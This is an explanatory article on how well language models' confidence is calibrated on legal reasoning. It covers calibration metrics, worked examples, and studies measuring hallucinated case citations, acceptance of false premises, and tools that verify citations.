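# Calibration and Expressed Confidence of Language Models on Legal Reasoning Tasks

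## What does it mean for a model's confidence in a legal answer to be calibrated?

Lawyers, litigants and some judges now put legal questions to language models. The answers are in fluent legal prose whether they are right or wrong, so readers need some other sign of which ones to trust. The usual candidate is a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. A model's confidence is calibrated when, at every score, the share of answers that are right equals the score, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

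The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. Glenn Brier published a method in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950 for scoring probability forecasts, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for their own systems. Much of the difficulty with calibration in law arises because legal answers, unlike predictions of whether it will rain, are not always clearly right or wrong.

### Why tone is no guide

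In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three consumer chatbots 60 questions about Indian contract law. In one question, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer, without giving written notice, hires someone else to complete the deal and sues the seller for the cost. The buyer cannot recover the money under India's amended Specific Relief Act, because section 20(2) requires at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity, a search engine that runs on a language model, instead gave a "7-day cure period" that does not exist in the Act. John and colleagues count this as a high-confidence error, meaning a wrong answer that the chatbot itself had rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for confidence.

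A reader who didn't have the statute at hand would have had little reason to doubt it, because many statutes set notice periods and seven days is an ordinary length for one.

The firm tone carries no information because the model uses it every time. A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a legal question is a firm legal statement, since judgments and textbooks are written that way. Training also encourages firm answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, repeat Kalai and colleagues' 2025 point that most benchmarks give zero marks both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. The prompt can also make a model sound more confident. John and colleagues told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist with the standing of a Supreme Court judge and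 to give a definitive verdict, and they accept that this may have raised the confidence they recorded.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people adjusted their trust to how confident a model sounded. A wrong answer is therefore more dangerous when the model sounds sure than when it expresses doubt. But if every answer comes with a warning, readers can't use the warnings to decide which answers to look up.

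### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers get confidence scores from three places, and each needs something different from the model.

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured from its token probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore get low probabilities whatever their quality. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36. Analysts usually correct for length, in this case by taking the twentieth root, which gives 0.95. Wording also affects the result, because "the claim fails" and "the action is barred" may split the probability although they mean the same thing. The method works best when the answer is a single letter or a yes or no. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026)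 used it this way on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which the model must pick the holding for which a United States court cited an earlier case. Demir read the probabilities that Qwen3-8B, a publicly downloadable model, assigned to the option letters.

In a variant, the model writes an answer and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "True" becomes the confidence score. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) classes both techniques as "white-box" because they require access to the model's internals. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. Decision models, a commercial product that appeared in September 2026, are a partial exception because they return a probability for each option the user supplies, though they write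 no text.

A model's **stated confidence** is the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Asking for this number works with any chatbot because it requires no access to the model's internals, which is why John and colleagues could use this method on Meta AI through WhatsApp. But the model generates the number by the same process as the answer, and small changes in the wording of the request can change it. Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, as it does in people. John and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, with 10 as most confident, but their request did not say that a 9 should mean being right nine times in ten. They decline to call their results a formal estimate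 of calibration.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** An analyst can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, at a raised temperature setting that lets its answers vary, and calculating the share that agree. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), a large early test of language models on American case law, used this method because probabilities were unavailable for three of its four models. It counted how often the varied answers matched the model's default answer.

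This sampling method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require many queries per question and a way to decide whether two answers are the same. That decision is easy when the answers are "affirmed" or "reversed", but not when each is a paragraph on the scope of a warranty. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to group the answers by meaning.

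Wang and colleagues also describe an upward bias in the simplest version of the method, which chooses the most frequent answer and measures its share on the same samples. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so its true agreement is 0.5. In ten samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the leading answer's share averages about 0.62. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another. This tends to underestimate agreement instead, because the first batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most frequent one. The new bias is smaller than the original on some questions and larger on others.

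Drawing more samples reduces the effect of chance, but agreement among them doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Different models can also agree on an error. Demir took a CaseHOLD passage citing *In re Bernal*, replaced the true holding with a similar-sounding one from another case, and added the option "none of these". All six text-generating models he tested picked the substitute.

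A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in writing is not, or the reverse. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the source of the confidence score. Most chatbot users see only the written text, so only the confidence expressed there matters to them.

### Measuring the match

Whatever the source, the test needs two things for each answer: the score, and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into groups (called bins) with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

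$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$. The terms acc and conf are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Take 100 legal answers from an imaginary model, which uses only three confidence scores.

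| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| All | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | | **0.125** |

The model answers correctly 71% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.125. Its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy in every confidence group. The gap is largest in the highest group, where ten answers marked 0.95 are wrong.

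A second model that gives the same 100 answers but attaches 0.71 to every one has an ECE of zero, because all the answers fall into a single group whose accuracy is 0.71. The second model is perfect by this measure, but its scores don't help a lawyer who has time to check only some of the answers choose which ones. With the first model, she can start with the 20 answers marked 0.60 and find ten mistakes, whereas checking 20 of the second model's answers at random will turn up about six.

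The second model lacks discrimination, the ability of the scores to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The first model has 71 right and 29 wrong answers, which make 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 970 of them and ties in 689, so the AUROC is about 0.64. For the second model every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

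AUROC has the opposite blind spot. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the first model could mark its answers 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 in place of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and keep its 0.64, although its calibration would be far worse. Neither number can stand in for the other. Demir's experiments have a real case of this. He trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one on another model's probabilities and one on the correct answers, and their ECEs were almost identical at 0.025 and 0.023. Their AUROCs were 0.777 and 0.889. (His AUROC measures how well the probability of "none of these" separates the questions with no correct holding from the rest, a close relative of the version above.)

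The Brier score tries to capture both properties at once. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. In the example, the first model scores about 0.209 and the second about 0.206, so the second does slightly better even though it cannot rank its answers. The first model's overconfidence raises its score by more than its ranking ability lowers it. If its three confidence scores were corrected to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, the true accuracies of the three groups, its Brier score would fall to 0.193, which is better than the second model's.

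A good Brier score does not require accurate answers. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 0.25 confidence each time is wrong three times out of four, but scores 0.1875 on average, better than every model in the example. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unknowable. Several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

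ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel each other out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.80 confidence, half about Supreme Court cases and half about trial courts, and gets 48 of the first 50 and 32 of the second 50 right. Because 80 of the 100 answers are right, the model looks perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer who asks only about trial courts gets answers that are marked 0.80 and are right 64% of the time. Calibration is measured on a particular set of questions and guarantees nothing about a single answer or a different set.

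Developers could publish calibration figures but mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Small neural networks of the early 2000s typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the leading networks of the day did not, and that calibration worsened as the error rate fell. Similarly, language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before developers train them to follow instructions and please users. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that this training damages calibration even where it improves accuracy.

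Temperature scaling, a common repair, works on the finished model. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. The analyst chooses the $T$ that fits best on a set of questions with known answers and then applies it to new questions. This does not change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

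Suppose the 100 answers above were all to yes-or-no questions. With $T = 2$, the score 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.80 becomes 0.67 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. The ECE drops from 0.125 to about 0.027. The order of the answers doesn't change, though, so the AUROC is still 0.64 and the lawyer's list of answers to check is no better.

Dahl and colleagues tried a rescaling of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all since replaced. It generally reduced calibration error, most of all for GPT-4 and Llama 2. But Llama 2 improved because the rescaling compressed all of its scores into the range from 0 to 0.3. Users may be right to distrust everything Llama 2 writes about case law, but such uniformly low scores give them little help in choosing what to check first. The other three models stayed poorly calibrated for scores between 0.2 and 0.4.

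Like every measure above except the raw scores, rescaling needs an answer key, which is often hard to establish in law.

### What counts as the right answer in law

Some legal questions have answers that anyone can look up, such as who wrote the majority opinion, which court decided the case, or what its citation is. Dahl and colleagues built several of their tasks from questions like these and marked the answers against existing databases of American cases. Calibration means the same thing for these questions as for weather forecasts. If a model gives 0.9 confidence to each of a hundred answers about who wrote an opinion, ninety should match the record, and checking them requires no theory of law. CaseHOLD more or less fits this category too, since its correct option is the description that the citing court wrote.

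Dahl and colleagues asked language models whether an appeal court had affirmed or reversed the court below. The court record shows what the court did, but not whether it was right or whether another panel would have done the same, and a five-to-four decision is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. A calibrated score of 0.7 for "reversed" therefore means that courts reversed in seven out of ten cases given that score. That may be what a litigant wants to know, but it doesn't tell a judge what the law requires.

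Measuring calibration against case outcomes has two further problems. First, a model can be perfectly calibrated by using only the base rate. If an appeal court affirms 71% of the decisions that reach it, a model can achieve this by answering "affirmed" with confidence 0.71 every time, without reading any case. This is the useless second model from the worked example, and it can arise naturally with outcome data. Second, a model may remember the case. When Demir gave models only a case's citation, with no surrounding passage, the strongest still picked its holding in about three of four questions, compared with one in five by chance. Confidence on a decided case may therefore reflect recall, which is impossible for a dispute that no court has yet decided.

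The legal record does not settle a contested question, because competent judges who know all the materials still disagree. In an example from John and colleagues, India amended its Specific Relief Act in 2018, and lawyers disputed whether the change applied to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court held in *Katta Sujatha Reddy* in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues treat the point as still open and wanted a reliable system to flag the uncertainty. Meta AI treated it as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. One can fault Meta AI for missing that the judgment had been recalled. It is harder to say what the right score would have been, since the prompt demanded a definitive verdict and there was no agreed one.

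Whether a model is calibrated on contested legal questions can depend on what the answer key records. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges would answer yes to each question in a set, and that one model answers yes every time with confidence 0.6 while another does so with confidence 1.0. If the key records the majority view, "yes" is always correct, so the first model has an ECE of 0.4 and the second has an ECE of zero. If the key records what one randomly assigned judge decided, "yes" is correct 60% of the time, so the first model has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 0.4. On contested questions, choosing the key is as much a legal and political decision as a statistical one.

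Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better search can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and remains however much the model has read. A model might give an answer a probability of 0.6 because it never saw the governing statute or because the statute is ambiguous, and the standard measures treat these cases alike. A lawyer should look up the statute in the first case and needs an argument for her reading of it in the second. One way to score a model on ambiguous law is to compare its probabilities with how human judges divide, which researchers call human calibration.

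Most grading schemes don't allow that comparison. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives its automated grader one authoritative answer per question and instructs it to mark any reply without a clear conclusion as incorrect. In its example, the authoritative answer is yes if the claimant files within thirty days, and the reply "It depends on the facts" is marked wrong. The rule is sensible for that question because the reply omits a condition that the law states plainly. A grader that applied the same rule to the Indian amendment would penalise the most accurate short answer available.

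Separating open legal questions from those whose facts determine the outcome is possible but requires judgment. *GRACE* (2026), a collection of questions on Canadian statutes, has a category for uncertainty questions with its own standard for a good answer. A language model audits a sample of the collection and flags any question in that category whose facts determine the outcome. Whether a question in the sample counts as open therefore depends on the auditing model's interpretation of the statute.

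Human grading doesn't fully settle which answers are correct either. In the robustness checks for *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, automated grades followed expert grades closely overall but differed most on answers where the human graders disagreed more among themselves. The right-or-wrong labels used to calculate ECE are least reliable for those answers.

Benchmark designers often leave out questions that lack a clear answer. Dahl and colleagues dropped ambiguous outcomes, such as partial reversals. For their task on whether two Supreme Court cases agree, they took labels from Shepard's, a commercial citation service, dropped the neutral and unclear ones, and reduced the rest to "agree" or "disagree". This is a reasonable way to get a clear answer key, but a calibration figure from such a test doesn't cover a user's question about a partial reversal or a doubtful precedent.

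## How often do general-purpose models misstate the law, and does their confidence show it?

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues at Yale and Stanford made the first systematic measurement of how often general-purpose models misstate the law, using questions whose answers are in the court record. They sent more than 800,000 queries about United States federal cases to four models, which gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, later gave the range as 58% to 82%, but the paper itself reports 88%. The models date from 2023, so today's rates are probably different. The study is still useful because it measured errors and confidence on the same questions, and because the pattern of errors helps explain newer results.

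### Random cases from the federal courts

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, which hold federal trials. They sampled at random within each year, and within each region for the lower courts, so no period or place dominates the set, which runs from 1794 to 2019. Few lawyers will have heard of most of these cases.

In their study, a hallucination is an answer that conflicts with the legal record. They did not count answers that merely depart from the model's training text, partly because a lawyer sometimes wants an argument nobody has made before. They also did not count refusals to answer, which affects several of the results below.

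Dahl and colleagues asked fourteen kinds of question. The easiest concern whether a case exists, which court decided it, where to find it and who wrote the opinion. Others require the text of the opinion, such as a quotation from it or an earlier case that it cites. The hardest ask whether two cases agree, or what a case decided. For nine of the fourteen, they could check the models' answers against existing databases. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models. The figures below are its rates of false answers on six of the nine when the prompt began with three solved examples.

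| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Name a case the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Quote the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

A model can get the zero error rate in the top row without knowing the case, because the prompt included the citation and *U.S. Reports* publishes only Supreme Court decisions. A citation to an appeals decision leaves 13 possible courts and a citation to a district court decision leaves 94, and GPT-4's error rate rose with that number.

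Random guessing on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a court affirmed or reversed, would be wrong about 50% of the time. The models did little better when asked whether two Supreme Court cases agree with each other, with error rates between 45% and 50% over 5,000 pairs of cases.

The bottom row shows the fewest errors on the most obscure cases because GPT-4 refused to answer more often there. According to the study's online appendix, it declined to give a citation for 18% of Supreme Court cases, 53% of appeals cases and 73% of district court cases. Subtracting the refusals and false answers leaves correct answers for about 14%, 0.5% and 0.1% of cases. GPT-4 did refuse more often where its knowledge was weaker, which is a confidence signal of a sort. But its willingness to answer was not a reliable sign of accuracy, since almost all the district court citations it gave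 were false.

Refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly for a verbatim quotation from an appeals court opinion, it always declined. But after seeing three sample quotations in the prompt, it always supplied one, and the quotations it gave were all false.

A model's accuracy on whether cases exist can be misleading if it is tested only on real ones. When asked directly whether real cases existed, GPT-3.5 was wrong less than 1% of the time, but it also accepted 80% of the appeals cases that Dahl and colleagues had invented, with names like *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. It was saying yes to nearly everything. GPT-4 accepted at most 7% of the invented cases and wrongly rejected between 17% and 24% of the real ones. The appendix describes this as a tendency to deny that any case exists, which is too harsh because GPT-4 was telling real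 cases from invented ones, although a name like SolarFlare may have made that easy.

### Catching errors without an answer key

No database records the central holding of a case in a form that a computer can compare with a written answer. For this and four similar questions, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice at a raised temperature and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. Two of the researchers also independently marked the answers to 100 queries. Their agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was about as good as their agreement with each other (0.79).

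GPT-4 contradicted itself 60% of the time on the holdings of Supreme Court cases, and GPT-3.5 did so 73% of the time. Dahl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself 14.3% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

These figures are lower bounds because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the test. When asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation ended there, although many such cases go back to a lower court and continue. It usually gave the same answer both times, so it contradicted itself on only 8% of those questions.

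In a contradictory pair, at least one of the two answers must be false, so contradictions on 60% of cases guarantee only that at least 30% of individual answers are wrong.

The true error rate can be much higher than the contradiction test indicates. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of these machine-written holdings by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the answers that passed were false. The error rate for this set was 62% by the test and 86% by the hand check. Neither percentage describes the models in general, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose answers that had passed the test where they could.

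### Where the errors cluster

With the checkable questions pooled, all four models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases with PageRank, a score for how central a case is in the citation network, and errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. The models did best on the Warren Court (1953–1969) and worst on the oldest and newest cases. Presumably recent cases have had less time to collect the later opinions and commentary from which a model could learn about them.

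A court's fame doesn't fully explain how well the models did on its cases. Among the courts of appeals, they did well on the Second and Ninth Circuits, which cover New York and California, and poorly on most circuits in the middle of the country. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential of these courts.

When the models named the wrong judge, they often chose from the same few. Llama 2 credited far too many Supreme Court opinions to Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 credited too many to John McLean. This can mislead anyone who measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer, because a model may keep giving a stock answer whether or not it fits the case.

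Litigants without a lawyer are the most exposed to these errors. Their cases usually begin in local trial courts, and the models were least accurate about these courts. These litigants are also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

### Questions with a false premise

A person new to an area of law may ask a question that contains a mistake. Dahl and colleagues tested models on two kinds of these questions. They asked what a named judge had argued in a dissent when that judge hadn't dissented, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case it had never overruled. They counted any reply that didn't supply the requested detail as a success.

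| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, courts of appeals | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

The table gives the share of questions in which the model accepted the false premise. GPT-4, the most accurate model elsewhere, described an imaginary dissent about twice as often as GPT-3.5. Llama 2 often rejected the question by claiming that the case or judge did not exist, though both were always real, so its near-perfect scores don't reflect better knowledge.

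The overruling question also came with an instruction to provide only the year. This left little room to object to the premise, so some of the errors in the last column may come from following the format. The dissent question had no such instruction, so its results are better evidence that the models accept a user's assumptions. Litigants commonly ask leading questions, such as "when did they overturn that case?", and a fluent answer can reinforce a mistaken assumption.

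### Did confidence fall when the answers were wrong?

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did not expose the probabilities behind their answers, so Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence by drawing ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and measuring the share that matched the model's default answer. They sorted these confidence scores into ten groups of equal size to compute the expected calibration error, and corrected for the bias that grouping introduces. The appendix also gives the error after rescaling the scores to fit the known answers.

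| Model | Calibration error | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but had a larger calibration error than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

PaLM 2 scored well because its confidence was low when its answers were wrong. When asked for the citation of an appeals case, it was wrong essentially every time, but its calibration error was only 0.004. The ten samples must almost never have matched the default answer, so its confidence, like its accuracy, was close to zero.

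GPT-4 repeated its mistakes across samples. When asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, it was right about 20% of the time with a calibration error of 0.45, which implies an average confidence of around 0.65. Llama 2 was the extreme case: with three solved examples in the prompt, it said in nearly every sample that real cases were fake, and its calibration error was about 1.0. For Supreme Court cases, the last example was a fake case with the answer "No", which Llama 2 may have copied.

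A user could approximate this test by asking a chatbot the same question again. PaLM 2 would often have given a different answer the second time, which is a useful warning, while GPT-4 was more likely to repeat the error. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's hallucinations were more likely to mislead. But they report no measure of discrimination, so their results don't show how well repetition would have separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones.

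Rescaling brought the calibration error of all four models to 0.051 or below, but a low error does not mean the confidence scores are useful. On whether an appeals court affirmed or reversed, every model had an error of 0.001 or less after rescaling but was about as accurate as a coin flip. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would produce the same error without helping a lawyer decide which answers to keep.

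### ChatGPT's citations from 2023 to 2025

Newer models do better at drafting, though the improvement hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was once the default for free users. They built the requests by working backwards from real court filings that contained AI-generated errors. One request was for an objection on behalf of a woman whom a magistrate judge would not excuse from court fees. It included a description of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

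The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a non-profit. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at a page that contains *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count real cases cited for something the case never decided, so the rates are again a lower bound on citation errors.

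The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and Liu and colleagues found that this increase was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and the study does not cover its successors.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the eight models could search the web while drafting, so the figure for GPT-5.1 could describe a model working from memory or one that searched and still got citations wrong. The two problems call for different remedies.

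Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from later courts, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o release that cited the widest range of cases. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases but had the lowest error rate, even though the 2024 results suggest that models citing obscure cases should make more mistakes. How well known the cases are therefore can't fully explain the error rates.

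Small error rates add up over a document. The drafts averaged about 11 citations, and if errors were independent, a draft with that many would contain at least one false citation 13% of the time at GPT-4o's best rate and 53% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in some drafts, which would lower both figures, but GPT-5.1 also cites more cases than average, which would raise its figure.

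The 58% in 2024 and 6.57% in 2026 are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. Dahl and colleagues asked about cases picked at random, while a model drafting a brief chooses what to cite and can stick to cases that appeared often in its training data. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which is closer to the older test, had 20 models supply citations from memory for passages drawn from 1,000 real American opinions. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing a citation, and larger models and models trained on legal text did little better. So the fall in false citations between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is probably due partly to which cases the models chose to cite, as well as to what they had learned.

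Neither newer study measured calibration as Dahl and colleagues did. The closest evidence is from *LegalCiteBench*, which found that prompts inviting the models to express uncertainty made confident fabrication less common but did not end it. The problem is worse in a finished brief, because the format of a legal citation has no place for doubt, so an invented case looks exactly like a real one.

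### Can a model find the false citations?

If a model's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, a second system might look for them. Liu and colleagues built a test from the 300 machine-written holdings mentioned earlier and 1,000 excerpts of appeal briefs filed before 2022. They inserted five kinds of errors into half of the excerpts. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a database lookup can catch an invented citation or a mismatched name, but somebody has to read the opinion to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misstated holding.

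Each model had up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web and read opinions. The tests also included Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table shows the share of errors that the two best systems found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 84% |
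| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| Share of its warnings that were correct | 41% | 76% |

Without the search tools, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors. With them it found 84%, but about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. A law clerk using GPT-5 would miss few invented cases but waste a good deal of time on false alarms. She would waste less time with Claude Code but miss more invented cases. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because a typical filing contains far fewer errors than the test did.

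GPT-5's perfect scores on invented citations also overstate its ability to spot fakes. Liu and colleagues used made-up names of law reports in those citations so that none could match a real case by accident. An invented citation that names a real series of reports, with a plausible volume and page, should be harder to spot.

The systems' trouble with page numbers came as much from lack of access as from lack of ability. Many opinions have official page numbers only in Westlaw or its competitor LexisNexis, and a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

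The test also contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated a gap in one database as proof that a case did not exist. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of these citations from other sources and internally marked another 33 as unresolved. But the required answer listed only the errors found, so a reader could not tell the unresolved citations from the confirmed ones. A list of those 33 would be one of the more useful outputs of a tool meant to tell lawyers what to check.

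Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors. The systems found more than ten slips in briefs that lawyers wrote before chatbots existed, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Most were typing mistakes in citations to real cases.

### What reaches the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers faced sanctions for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that involve such errors. In an undated *Legal Reader* post, Dan Ivtsan of the court-reporting company Steno put the count at more than 1,600. Liu and colleagues combined Charlotin's data with their own and counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing each year.

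These counts show that the problem has persisted despite sanctions and better models. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with a model's help. For example, if lawyers and litigants file 10,000 such documents in one year, 10% contain a false citation, and courts notice one in five of those, the database gains 200 entries. If they file 60,000 the next year, only 4% contain a false citation, and courts, now more alert, notice one in four, the database gains 600 entries. That is three times as many, although the error rate has fallen by more than half.

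The number of known cases of false citations kept rising while the rate of false citations in ChatGPT's drafts fell from about 25% to 1.23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that cheaper drafting will bring more filings, so judges and opposing lawyers will have more to check even if each new model errs less often than the last.

The counts also miss many errors. If an opponent spots a false citation and the filer withdraws it before the judge rules, there may be no decision to record. Invented cases are fairly easy to expose because a search finds nothing, but a busy court may never discover that a real case was cited for something it didn't hold, since someone has to take the time to read it.

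## How often do legal-research products err, and do they warn the user?

Legal publishers have sold their AI products on the promise that a tool won't invent cases if it searches a real law library before answering. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long shared most of the American market for legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both released tools that search the company's own collections and write an answer from the documents they find. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in an interview that looking things up first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

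Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three of these tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product with a smaller library. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. GPT-4 erred more often on the same questions without a library to search. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the work in 2025, but the tests ran from March to May 2024. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by early June 2024, so the rates describe products that lawyers may no longer be using.

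### How the products find the law and write about it

All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The vendors publish little about their own versions, but the general method is well known. Software converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A search system uses the embedding to find the documents that seem closest to the question, sometimes adding a keyword search. It may then filter the results and extract the useful passages. A language model receives the question and passages in a single prompt and uses them to write an answer with links to the sources.

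Retrieval helps with simple questions, such as what year a court decided a case. A language model working from memory will probably get *Brown v. Board of Education* right, but it may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure case. With retrieval, the year is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam.

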